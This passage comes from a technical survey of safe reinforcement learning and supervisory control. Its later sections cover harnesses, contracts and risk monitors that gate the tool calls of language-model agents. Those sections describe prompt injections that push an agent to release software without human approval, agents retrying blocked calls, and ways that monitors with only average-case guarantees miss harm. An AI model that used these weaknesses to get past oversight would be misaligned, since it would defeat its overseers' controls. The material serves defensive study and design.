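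A learner that knows nothing about the plant can't avoid all harm, because it can't tell which actions are harmful before trying them. Learning methods therefore give weaker guarantees than methods for known models. Some limit harm during training, some need a simulator or old records, and some depend on the accuracy of a learned estimate.

### Limits on each change of policy

Many learning algorithms run a policy for a while, change it slightly in response to what happened, and repeat. Achiam and three co-authors introduced a well-known algorithm of this kind, *constrained policy optimization* or CPO, in 2017. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the old policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. Its theorem bounds the new policy's true expected cost:

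J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

As before, J_C is the expected discounted cost, d is the limit and γ is the discount factor. The step size δ limits the average difference between the new policy and the old one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical policies. The *cost advantage* of an action is the cost it adds compared with following the old policy in the same state. The new policy has an average cost advantage in each state, and ε is the largest absolute value of these averages.

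The error term is needed because the learner's data come from states that the old policy visits, while the new policy visits slightly different ones. A change in behaviour has roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps to move the plant into different states, and the cost accumulates over a similar number of steps, which is why the term contains the square of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the error term is about 140. If no step costs more than 1, the largest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The theorem covers every update during training, but with settings like these its bound allows any policy, even one that does harm at every step. Reducing the error term to 1 would require a step size δ about 20,000 times smaller.

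*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), by Zhao and colleagues, applies the same approach to the highest cost in a run. The state includes a number M, the highest cost so far, and the algorithm counts only the increases in M. If four steps cost 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. They add up to 0.9, which is the maximum, so an algorithm designed for totals can handle it. The update rule accepts a new policy only if

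estimated expected maximum + 2(H + 1) × ε × √(δ/2) ≤ w.

Here H + 1 is the number of steps, w is the limit, and ε is the largest average advantage for the increases. The second term is a margin for the same kind of error as in CPO. Because the margin counts towards the limit, a policy that passes the test keeps the expected maximum within w. For harm that either happens or doesn't, this bounds the probability that it happens at any point in the run.

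However, the margin can be far larger than the cost limit. With 1,000 steps, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the margin is 1.41, so under a limit of 0.05 the estimate would have to be below −1.36, even though the maximum of costs that are each 0 or 1 can't be negative. A learner that followed the rule exactly could hardly change its policy. The algorithm that Zhao and colleagues run only approximates the rule, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. They also state that without prior knowledge of the plant, nobody can guarantee a hard limit on every step during training.

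In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) use such knowledge to aim for no violations during training. A safety filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A policy that always has this protection might never learn to be safe without it, so they add an *imaginary cost*, which measures how much more dangerous the next state would have been without the correction. A simulator calculates this cost, and the policy learns to keep it at zero. After training, they remove the filter.

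The filter's proof covers vehicles that avoid obstacles on a flat surface. It requires a simulator that matches the plant exactly, no randomness, very short time steps and at most one dangerous obstacle at a time. Sun and colleagues also have not formally proved that zero *expected* imaginary cost means zero expected violation once the filter is removed. The method does not cover the example machine, because the machine's harm is random.

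### How fast the total violation grows

Another approach is to bound the total violation over the whole of training. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give every state an unknown cost c(s) between 0 and 1 and call the state unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold τ. The total violation over T steps is

C = Σ max(c(s_t) − τ, 0).

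A safe step adds zero, so it can't make up for an unsafe one. The learner divides its experience into episodes of H steps and does the following before each one:

1. It classifies a state as unsafe if the average of its observed costs, minus an allowance for chance, exceeds τ.
2. It also rules out any state in which every action has at some time led to a state already ruled out, and repeats this back to the start of the episode.
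3. It picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among the actions that remain.

The second step applies the state removal of classical supervisory control to the transitions observed so far. The learner assumes that everything is safe until it has evidence otherwise, so it can enter a harmful state many times before classifying it as unsafe. Suppose the machine's harmed state has a cost of 1, every other state has a cost of 0, and the threshold is 0.5. With 100,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the formula for the allowance implies about 125 visits to the harmed state before the learner classifies it as unsafe. The number is this high because the method allows for noise in the cost readings. An owner can avoid these repeated visits by specifying beforehand which states are harmful, but the learner must still observe each harmful transition at least once. After observing enough failed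 repairs, it goes slow except in the last two steps of an episode, when running can no longer lead to harm before the episode ends.

The theorem says that with high probability the total violation is at most of order

√(S × T) + S² × A × H²,

apart from constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 states and a million steps, the first term is 10,000. If each unsafe step had a violation of 1, that would be 1% of all steps. But the total adds up the *sizes* of the violations. If unsafe states exceed the threshold by only 0.1, a total of 10,000 allows 100,000 unsafe steps, or 10%.

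The second term makes the bound much weaker. With two actions and episodes of ten steps, that term is 2 million, which is more than the largest total violation possible in a million steps. The first term becomes larger only after about 40 billion steps. The theorem therefore describes how violation grows in very long training, but an owner who trains for a million steps can't use it to limit harm.

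Xiong and colleagues also give a lower bound of order √(S × T), so no algorithm can guarantee slower growth in every plant. For example, suppose a plant spends 10,000 steps in each of 100 states, and each state's cost is either at the threshold or 0.01 above it. If single readings vary by about 1, the average of 10,000 readings is uncertain by about 0.01, so the learner can't reliably tell the safe states from the unsafe ones. If all the states are unsafe, a million steps with a violation of 0.01 each add up to a total violation of 10,000. The learner could avoid every doubtful state, but it would then lose the reward from the safe ones.

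This worst case consists of many tiny violations, but harm to a person is usually all or nothing. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least g, the first term becomes S/g, which doesn't grow with T. With 100 states and g = 0.5, that term is 200, but the second term remains. The learner still does harm during training, and the theorem guarantees only that the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. The reward lost compared with the best completely safe policy also grows only as the square root of T.

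### Estimating the probabilities first

If the owner can sample the plant before the learner starts, the harm during training can be limited much more directly. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needs only a range for each transition probability, and they show how to obtain the ranges from samples. They try each action in each state many times, count the outcomes and calculate a *Clopper–Pearson interval* for each probability. Its upper end is the probability at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur with probability only τ/2. The lower end follows in the same way from counts as high as the observed one. For an outcome that never occurs in n trials, the upper end is

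1 − (τ/2)^(1/n).

Each interval has at most a τ chance of missing the true probability. If the model has ψ possible transitions, all the intervals contain their true probabilities with probability at least 1 − ψτ. The shield therefore limits the risk of every policy it admits with at least that probability.

The machine has eight possible transitions, so 95% confidence in all of them allows τ = 0.05/8, or 0.00625. Suppose the owner wants a risk of at most 1% over 1,000 steps, and the test repairs fail about as often as expected. The shield must assume that repairs fail at the upper end of the interval:

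| Test repairs | Failures seen | Upper end of interval | Repairs allowed | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5.6% | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.79% | 1 | 4.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.22% | 4 | 4.03 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.13% | 7 | 4.06 |
| probability known | – | 0.1% | 10 | 4.08 |

More samples raise the reward, but with diminishing returns. Testing 100,000 repairs on the real machine would cause harm about 100 times, just to justify seven repairs per run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the samples come from a simulator or from earlier operation. Training is safe from the first episode as long as the simulator or the records reflect the real plant. The 5% chance of a wrong interval is in addition to the 1% risk of harm.

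Using the observed frequencies directly would be simpler but dangerous. In about 90% of cases, 100 test repairs produce no failures. The estimated risk of a repair is then zero, so a shield that uses this estimate allows unlimited repairs, and the true risk over 1,000 steps is 28%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. A shield based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the risk limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields stayed within the limit, and were well below it when there were few samples. Their reward rose with the sample size and came close to that of a shield given the exact probabilities. On a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave such wide intervals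 that no shield could meet the limit.

These safety measurements are rough, because each uses only 45 episodes, 15 from each of three training runs. A policy with a 5% risk of harm per episode would get through all 45 without harm about 10% of the time. The experiments are therefore useful mainly as evidence about reward.

The calculation for the machine assumed that the owner knows which transitions are possible. Without that knowledge, no number of harmless trials can prove that a harmful outcome is impossible. For this case, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every possible transition has some minimum probability. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 minus that minimum, they conclude that no other outcome exists.

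The guarantee can fail if the assumed minimum probability is too high. Suppose the machine's owner assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%. With three states and four actions, there are 36 conceivable transitions, and at 95% confidence the method needs 724 test repairs without a failure to conclude that repairs never fail. The true failure rate is 0.1%, so the chance of such a series is 48%.

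A second theorem limits the reward lost by learning the model from samples. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most

2B × (e + ηh/(κ + ηh)).

The first term, e, comes from approximating the minimum risk. In the second, η is the largest distance between the true probabilities and any other probabilities in the learned ranges, h is the longest expected time until the run has either done harm or become permanently safe, and κ is how far below the risk limit some policy stays in the worst case. With a limit of 1%, κ can't be more than 0.01. If κ is 0.01, η is 0.001 and h is 100 steps, the second term is 0.91, so the policy may lose almost the entire range of possible reward. To lower that term to 0.1, η would have to be about 90 times smaller. The theorem also requires the learned model to have the same possible transitions as the true one.

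### Learned estimates of risk

Large or continuous plants have too many states to sample one by one. A learner can instead train a *critic*, usually a neural network that estimates the future cost of an action. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines a critic with a risk budget. Its shield, ProSh, limits the expected discounted cost, and the critic estimates the lowest such cost still achievable after each action.

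If the agent's proposal would exceed the budget, ProSh mixes in the action that the critic rates safest. For example, with a budget of 0.05, a proposal whose estimated cost is 0.08 and a safest action that costs 0.02, it would choose each with probability one half, ignoring the discount on the next step. The theorem says that the expected cost of the resulting policy is at most

starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

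where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The starting budget must be enough for the action that looks safest. The paper gives slightly different constants in different places, but in each version the excess is proportional to Δ and grows as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the machine's owner limits discounted harm to 0.05 with γ = 0.99. A critic error of 0.001, as large as the whole risk of a repair, raises the guaranteed limit to 0.25. The bound holds throughout training, but Δ is largest at the start, when the critic has learned almost nothing. The owner can't measure Δ, because that would require knowing the true minimum costs. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action and tries them all often enough, Δ tends to zero. For neural networks, this requires stronger assumptions. Starting with a budget below the limit leaves some room for error.

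The theorem about reward covers only plants without randomness. In a random plant, ProSh must also divide the budget among the possible next states, which it does with a fixed formula based on the critic's estimates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn how to divide the budget.

ProSh was tested against five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two tasks that require fast movement, and after a few steps on two that require driving in circles. On the two hardest, which require reaching a goal among hazards, its average cost stayed near or below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. CPO was reported as unsafe on all six tasks, which fits its weak bound. PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining budget to the state and adjusts the reward, was safe on every task but earned very little reward on the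 two goal tasks.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) estimate the safety of whole manoeuvres, called *options*, such as "drive to the next intersection". A set of logical rules gives the probability that each single step is safe. A critic learns the probability that the entire option ends without a violation by multiplying the safety of the current step by the estimated safety of the rest. The shield then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's safety and rescales the results to sum to 1.

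Their theorem shows that repeated calculation leads to a single correct answer if no option lasts longer than a fixed number of steps. It doesn't limit the number of violations, and the shield can be very mild even with a perfect critic. Treat "run" and "repair" as options that last one step, and suppose the agent runs a worn machine 80% of the time. Running is safe with probability 0.95 and repairing with probability 0.999. The shield lowers the share of "run" only to

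0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.999), or about 79.2%.

The shield works best when a dangerous option is almost certain to end badly. That was the case in the experiments, where an agent had to find its way through a simulated city without hitting pedestrians. On a map where the agent's previous move sometimes repeated itself, a critic trained beforehand reduced violations during training by 98% compared with a shield that judged single steps, and a critic that learned alongside the policy reduced them by 75%. On a larger map, Ascari and colleagues report almost no violations with the pretrained critic. These improvements are large, but an owner can't derive a limit on risk from them.

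### Certifying a policy after training

*Conformal prediction* measures the error of a learned model without assuming anything about how the model works. Suppose someone compares a model's predictions with 99 new runs and sorts the errors by size. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the first 99.

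Ma and colleagues use this to certify that a policy is safe over a fixed number of steps. They train a neural network to predict the plant's next state and then compare its predictions with 1,000 new runs under the finished policy. This gives a margin of error for each step, chosen so that a run stays within all the margins with probability 1 − α. They then predict the run from each of N new starting states. A starting state passes if every state within the margins is safe. If v is the fraction that pass, the theorem says that the probability of a safe run is at least

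(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

The square root allows for the chance that the starting states in the sample were unusually easy, and δ is the probability that this allowance is too small. Ma and colleagues use α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the result is 0.83, so the certificate can't rule out a 17% risk. Certifying 99% would take much stricter settings, such as α = 0.004 and δ = 0.001 with about 150,300 starting states, all of which would have to pass.

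The theorem also assumes that the margins hold with probability 1 − α from *every* starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, so a 90% guarantee could mean that the margins always hold from nine starting states out of ten and never from the tenth. An owner who relies on the certificate should ask how the supplier justified the stronger assumption.

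The certificate applies to one fixed policy after training. It doesn't limit harm during training, and any later change to the policy requires new test runs. Ma and colleagues include the size of the margins and the predicted safety as additional training goals, so training favors policies that are easy to certify.

In seven simulated settings, their policies had the best combination of certified safety and reward. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the other methods had no useful certificate beyond 20 steps, while theirs had a high one for at least 50. A long certificate doesn't always mean a useful policy, since two rival methods had good certificates for a drone mainly because the drone had learned to stay almost still. The simpler statistical method of adding up the error probabilities of the separate steps usually gave about the same result as a more refined method for whole runs,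 and a better result on one drone task.

### Learning a supervisor

*Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Oura, Ushio and Sakakibara, 2021) studies plants that choose randomly among the events the supervisor enables. The probabilities are unknown and may depend in any way on which other events are enabled, so the proportional rule for disabled events is only one possibility.

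One approach is to write the requirement in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "every request eventually gets an answer", and then turn it into a stricter safety requirement. An automaton tracks the run and rejects it after more than K visits to certain states. With a larger K, the requirement excludes fewer acceptable runs, but the automaton needs more states.

A learner could try to find the best set of enabled events in each state, but with ten controllable events there are 1,024 sets. Oura and colleagues first learn controllers that enable at most one controllable event at a time, which leaves 11 choices. Learning has two stages:

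1. Find the *winning region*, the states from which some controller can certainly meet the safety requirement for ever, and the controllers that do so.
2. For the other states, find a controller that reaches the winning region with the highest possible probability.

The learned values then show which events a permissive supervisor can enable together. Enabling every event that some optimal controller would choose can lower the probability of success, because enabling more events changes their probabilities. These probabilities don't matter for staying inside the winning region, so the supervisor can enable all the events that keep the plant there.

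Oura and colleagues state that, with probability 1, the learner obtains the same supervisor that could be calculated if the probabilities were known. This guarantee applies to unlimited learning, and it provides neither a sufficient number of trials nor a limit on the harm done during them. Unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a learner without a model has to enter them to find out where they are.

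For the machine, a learner that must exclude harm has no evidence that repairs are unsafe until one fails, so it may include the worn state in the winning region until then. The first failure takes 1,000 repairs on average, and there is a 5% chance that none of the first 3,000 will fail. After a failure, the correct supervisor is again the one that allows only "slow".

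## Supervising the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent is harder to measure than a repair, which an owner can test thousands of times because one repair is much like the next. In such an agent, a language model decides which *tools* to call, for instance to send an email, delete a file or release software. Its decisions depend on everything it has read, so an attacker can change them by hiding instructions in a document or web page, a technique called *prompt injection*. Probabilities measured before the attack may no longer apply.

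Classical supervisory control doesn't need those probabilities. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply it to the software between the model and its tools, which they call an *execution harness*. The model proposes a tool call, and the harness either executes it or returns an error. In their main example, an agent writes a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, waits for a human to approve the patch, and then releases it. A hidden instruction might tell the agent to release the patch immediately.

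### Approvals and budgets that actions use up

The harness uses a *Petri net* to keep track of what has happened. A Petri net has *places*, which hold marks, and *transitions*, which remove marks from some places and add them to others. (Marks are usually called "tokens", but in language models a token is a unit of text.) A transition can occur only if the places it draws on hold enough marks. The number of marks in each place, called the *marking*, is the state of the plant.

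An approval is a mark that appears when a human approves a release and disappears when the release starts, so releases can't outnumber approvals, however the agent words its request. An "approved" flag would be weaker because reading it doesn't use it up, so one approval could permit several releases. Marks can also enforce budgets. The example machine's limit of ten repairs is a place that starts with ten marks and loses one at each repair.

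A finite automaton can count approvals too, but unlike the approval place, it needs a maximum that the engineer fixes in advance. Each mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the patch that the human approved, so that the agent can't use the mark for a different patch.

The harness executes a proposed call only if it passes four checks:

1. The call corresponds to a controllable transition in the net.
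2. A separate validator accepts the call's arguments.
3. The net holds the marks that the transition needs.
4. The supervisor permits the transition in the current marking.

The guarantee covers which actions occur, in what order and how often. Gu and Zhu leave checking the content of an action to the validator, which they don't analyse, and to the tests and reviews in the workflow. If a human approves a harmful patch, the harness will release it.

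### Outcomes that the harness can't refuse

The harness can refuse the agent's own calls, messages and memory writes, so these events are controllable. Tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are uncontrollable. Gu and Zhu use this classification to run the classical state-removal procedure on the markings. They prove that a safe and nonblocking supervisor that decides from the current marking exists if and only if the procedure does not remove the starting marking. If such a supervisor exists, the procedure returns the maximally permissive one. This requires a finite number of markings, which can grow exponentially with the size of the net. The supervisor is computed in advance, and the harness only looks up its decisions at run time.

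Applying the procedure to the release agent revealed a fault in the deployment process. Publishing is forbidden during the freeze that follows an incident. In the first design, a release goes live as soon as its rollout finishes, and the harness can't stop a rollout once it has started. If an incident triggers a freeze during a rollout, the release may still go live. The procedure therefore removes every marking with a rollout under way, so no safe supervisor ever lets the agent release anything. If test results and human reviews are also uncontrollable, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

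Splitting the release into two phases solves the problem. The rollout now ends in a staging area, and a separate "publish" step makes it live. The harness can refuse that step. This version has 32 markings, the procedure keeps all 30 that are not forbidden, and the agent can complete its task.

An engineer could easily miss the fault by misclassifying one event. When Gu and Zhu treated the end of a rollout as controllable, the same one-phase design, with 30 markings, appeared to allow safe releases.

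### From the net to the running system

The proof so far is about the net. Gu and Zhu show that safety carries over to the running system under four assumptions:

- *Correct start.* The initial marking describes the system as it really is.
- *Faithful updates.* After every admitted action and every outside event, the new marking still describes the system. Internal steps, such as the model's reasoning, leave the marking correct.
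- *Complete list of harms.* Whenever the marking is not forbidden, the real system is safe.
- *Complete mediation.* Every consequential action by the agent passes through the four checks, and the harness records every outside event from an authenticated source.

Under these assumptions, a supervisor that is safe on the net keeps every state of the running system safe. The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. The system and the net match at the start, each step preserves the match, and the supervisor never lets the net enter a forbidden marking. Gu and Zhu also show by example that safety can fail if any one assumption is missing.

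The first and third assumptions depend on whoever writes the net. The fourth depends partly on isolating the agent and keeping its credentials out of its reach, and partly on prompt reports of outside events. Gu and Zhu think the interface that translates calls into transitions is the most error-prone part. A buyer should ask for evidence on each assumption separately, because the theorem assumes all four.

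The only experiment used a script in place of a language model. In each of 10,000 episodes per setting, the script proposed the steps of the workflow, sometimes too early, and, with a probability between 0 and 50%, followed an injected instruction to deploy. The harness allowed no deployment without approval, which was certain in advance because the net can't start a release without an approval mark. It completed every task but refused about 1.5 legitimate proposals per episode. The experiment doesn't measure how often a real model follows an injected instruction or abandons the task after a refusal.

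### When a refused agent tries again

In the classical theory, a disabled event doesn't happen. When a supervisor blocks a language-model agent's tool call, the agent receives an error message and may propose the same tool call again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. The maximally permissive supervisor can therefore lead to many more model calls than a stricter one.

In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent can go straight to its goal or first enter a room. Inside the room, one action is forbidden and the other leads to the goal. Entering is safe, so the maximally permissive supervisor allows it. Suppose the agent proposes to enter with probability 0.5 and, once inside, proposes the forbidden action with probability 0.99, perhaps because of an injected instruction. It then needs 100 calls on average to leave the room, so the expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 calls. Under a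 stricter supervisor that refuses entry, the expected total is 2. As the probability of the forbidden proposal approaches 1, the ratio between the two expected totals grows without limit.

In practice an owner would cap the number of calls. Both supervisors are equally safe, but with a cap of 20, the agent fails its task in about 41% of runs under the permissive supervisor and about one in a million runs under the strict one.

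To find the safe supervisor with the lowest expected cost, Gu and Zhu start from the maximally permissive one and estimate how likely the agent is to propose each action in each marking. Their supervisor then refuses a permitted action if admitting it and finishing the task from there has a higher expected cost than refusing it and waiting for another proposal. They prove that the result is the most permissive safe supervisor with the lowest expected cost.

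The rule only removes permissions, so a wrong estimate can't make the supervisor unsafe, but it can increase the expected number of calls. In one example, a bad estimate leads to the strict supervisor when the permissive one would have been better, and the expected number rises from 2 to 100. The results on the number of calls also assume that the agent draws each new proposal from the same probabilities after a refusal and can't see which actions the supervisor permits. A real model may learn from the refusal, repeat the same proposal or abandon the task.

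For the release agent, the rule determines whether the tests and the security scan may run in either order. Suppose that when the tests have run but the scan has not, the agent proposes a premature release with probability *h* and the scan otherwise. In all other states, 15% of its proposals are useless and it divides the rest evenly among the available actions.

- If the tests go first, the agent needs 1/(1 − h) proposals on average to get to the scan.
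- If the scan goes first, it needs 1/0.85 proposals to get to the tests.
- If the supervisor refuses the tests at the outset, this adds 1/0.425 refusals on average before the agent proposes the scan.

The supervisor should therefore require the scan first when 1/(1 − h) − 1/0.85 > 1/0.425, or h > 43/60 (about 72%). Adding one place to the net enforces that order. With h = 0.9, premature requests add about 4.4 refusals per run under the maximally permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the one that minimizes expected refusals. With h = 0.98, the figures are 24.4 and 1.2. These figures are exact for the model, but the proposal probabilities are assumptions Gu and Zhu chose for illustration.

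### Supervisors built from written procedures

Many companies have written procedures for their workflows, though most have no Petri net of them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns the rules in such procedures into *contracts*, which specify what the agent must do and what it may assume about its environment. A typical contract requires approval before any refund and limits the amount to $42. The paper's system, ContrAgent, converts each contract into an automaton, checks every proposed call against it, and gives the agent the reason for each refusal.

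They tested it on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with 40 tasks in each of seven fields. The procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. With the model gemini-2.5-flash, the average results were:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| no procedure | 91% | 32% |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
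| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked by the prompt alone fell to 45%. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, as one would expect of a check that doesn't depend on the model.

The results for prompt injection need more careful interpretation. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models from the AgentDojo benchmark and counted an attack as stopped if a contract would have blocked one of its calls. The attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the contracts used each task's reference solution to decide which recipients and targets were legitimate, and a deployed system would not have that solution. A second set of contracts lowered the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues had derived those contracts from the same attacks and call the result an in-sample diagnostic. A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after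 a contract blocked its call.

ContrAgent blocks a call only when no continuation could satisfy the contract. Supervisory control is stricter because it accounts for every uncontrollable outcome. Given only a contract against publishing during a freeze, ContrAgent would let the one-phase rollout start, since it might finish before any incident. To prevent this, someone would have to notice the problem and write a contract against starting the rollout.

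*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the classical approach. It treats the run as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses the results. Solving the game shows which calls are unsafe and which make progress towards finishing the task. When MENTOR refuses a call, it also suggests a permitted next step. In the paper's experiments, agents under other methods often kept repeating blocked calls, as Gu and Zhu's theory predicts. But their calculation of this overhead assumes that the agent doesn't know what the supervisor permits, so it doesn't apply to MENTOR.

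Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts while complying with the manual. On a set of banking tasks, MENTOR's written feedback raised this share from 0% to 76% for the small model Llama 3.1 and from 82% to 90% for the stronger Qwen3.6. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 21% to 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 23% to 26%, a gain well within the standard error of about 6 points.

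A second version acts while the model is writing the call. It sets the probability of any token that can lead only to forbidden tool names to zero, raises the probability of tokens that lead to useful calls, and rescales the rest. Without the increase for useful calls, this would be the proportional rule of probabilistic supervisory control, applied to the tokens of a tool's name. This version helped Llama 3.1 on tasks where it had trouble following written feedback.

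MENTOR's analysis of the game is exact, but language models produce its inputs. One model translates the manual into logic, and another translates tool results written in ordinary language. Anand and colleagues check the translated manual against test cases and acknowledge that this doesn't prove it correct. Compliance dropped when they used weaker models for the translation. The percentages above therefore measure translation and analysis together on particular tasks, and no theorem bounds how often the system fails on other tasks.

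### A ledger for risky approvals

Rules about the order of tool calls cannot remove every risk. For example, a patch may pass every test and still bring down a service. If the owner accepts a small probability of such harm over a whole run, the harness can allocate part of that probability to each approved action.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) does this for agents that create further agents, which may create others. The new agents work in a *sandbox*, where outside controls make the specified harm impossible, so they use none of the risk budget. A governor deducts an allowance from the shared budget only when an agent requests a capability that could cause harm. With a budget of 1% and an allowance of 0.1% per action, the system can run hundreds of sandboxed agents and approve ten risky actions. If the governor instead deducted the allowance each time an agent was created, ten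 agents would exhaust the budget.

For each approved action *i*, the governor needs a certificate that

P(action i causes harm, given everything known before its approval) ≤ a_i,

and the allowances a_i must add up to at most the budget δ. The theorem says that the probability of any harm during the run is then at most δ. By the union bound, this probability is at most the sum of the separate risks, and the certificates keep that sum within δ on average. The actions needn't be independent, and the tree of agents may grow in any way.

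Wang's ledger doesn't supply the certificates, and a monitor that is right only on average isn't enough. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and the other half each cause harm with probability 0.002. A monitor that rates every request at 0.001 is right on average. But if the parent agent tends to pass on the difficult cases, the governor may see only the risky half. Ten approvals then use up a 1% budget while carrying a risk of about 2%. The condition therefore includes everything known before the approval, such as how the parent chose the request.

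Wang also calculates the risk of harm if agents pass on authority without a ledger. Suppose each agent with authority causes harm with probability 0.001 and creates a Poisson-distributed number of other agents, five on average. If one in ten of the new agents receives authority, the total risk is about 0.2%. At one in five, each agent with authority passes it to one other on average, and the risk rises to about 4.4%. At two in five, the chain of authority may never end, and the risk is about 80%. Making the agents more reliable would hardly reduce this risk. These results assume that the agents behave independently and that the tree has no maximum depth.

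Wang plans how to allocate the budget with a version of the linear program for constrained MDPs. The unknowns are the expected numbers of agents of each type working in each mode, and the constraints limit total risk and computing cost. The solution meets the whole-run limit if the certificates are valid. Wang's experiments are simulations with invented probabilities, and Wang states that they don't estimate the safety of deployed agents.

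### Monitors that estimate the risk

A monitor can instead learn the probabilities from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts that an expert has chosen, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It builds a Markov chain by counting how often each combination of facts follows another. At run time, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state onward and intervenes when this falls below a threshold.

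If the chain were exact and each intervention stopped the agent without causing harm, a threshold of 95% would keep the whole-run risk to at most 5%, because stopping can only remove harmful continuations. However, an intervention may instead give the agent a new prompt, after which it may behave in ways that the recorded runs don't cover. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example when a robot has left the stove on.

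Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also analyse how much data the chain needs, under standard assumptions. Rare events remain difficult to estimate. To avoid probabilities of zero, the method adds a small constant to the count of every transition that an expert considers possible. For events that the data don't contain, the engineer's choice of constant largely determines the estimate. Suppose the example machine has had 100 repairs without a failure. A constant of 1 gives an estimated failure rate of 1/102, about ten times too high, while a constant of 0.01 gives about 0.0001, ten times too low.

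In tests with household agents, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the task completions. The strictest version, which stopped the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but completed fewer tasks. In simulated driving, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. These results validate the warnings on the tested scenarios, but they don't establish that runs with an estimated 95% chance of staying safe will stay safe 95% of the time.

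Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, replace the hand-picked facts with a neural network that predicts how the run will develop and gives each proposed call a risk score. They set the thresholds by conformal prediction, using only safe runs for calibration. This controls how often the monitor interrupts a harmless agent but does not guarantee a limit on how much harm it misses. Evidence about missed harm comes from tests. In a live test, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 73% while preserving 90% of the task performance.

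*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses "certified" in two senses. A harness may enforce a rule exactly, if some procedure can decide whether the rule applies, or it may keep average risk within a limit, under stated assumptions about probabilities. Rules such as "never send personal data" need the second kind of certification, because only a fallible judge can decide what counts as personal data. Gu and Zhu describe the resulting gate as a constrained optimisation that penalises blocking harmless calls and requires expected risk to stay below a limit. The probabilities come from the stated assumptions, which an owner would have to check for the agent in question. Even if the assumptions hold, a limit on average risk does not solve the problem of selected requests that Wang describes.

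### Constrained MDPs in which each step is a token

Other researchers apply constrained MDPs to the text itself. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds the next token. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) uses this model with several learned costs, such as toxicity, and limits the expected discounted total of each. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) also learns its constraints from data.

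Text generation is an unusually simple plant. If the only events are the controller adding tokens, none are uncontrollable, and the only randomness is in the controller's own choices. The hard part is deciding which texts are harmful, and these methods leave that to a learned cost function.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim to keep every response within a safety budget, rather than only the average. They add the remaining budget to the state and impose a very large penalty once it runs out. They prove that if a policy has a finite expected cost when this penalty is infinite, its responses stay within the budget with probability 1.

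Their program, InferenceGuard, only approximates such a policy. It generates several possible continuations and uses a small neural network to estimate which will turn out well. In tests it produced safe responses 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. The theorem doesn't cover the program's approximations, so the 91.04% figure doesn't contradict it. The experiments use language models as cost functions, so even a perfect policy would be safe only as measured by those models.

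Discounting weakens this budget, as it does any long-run bound. With a budget of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, a response could contain a token with the full cost of 1 after about 300 harmless tokens and stay within the budget.

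## Judging a guarantee by its theorem

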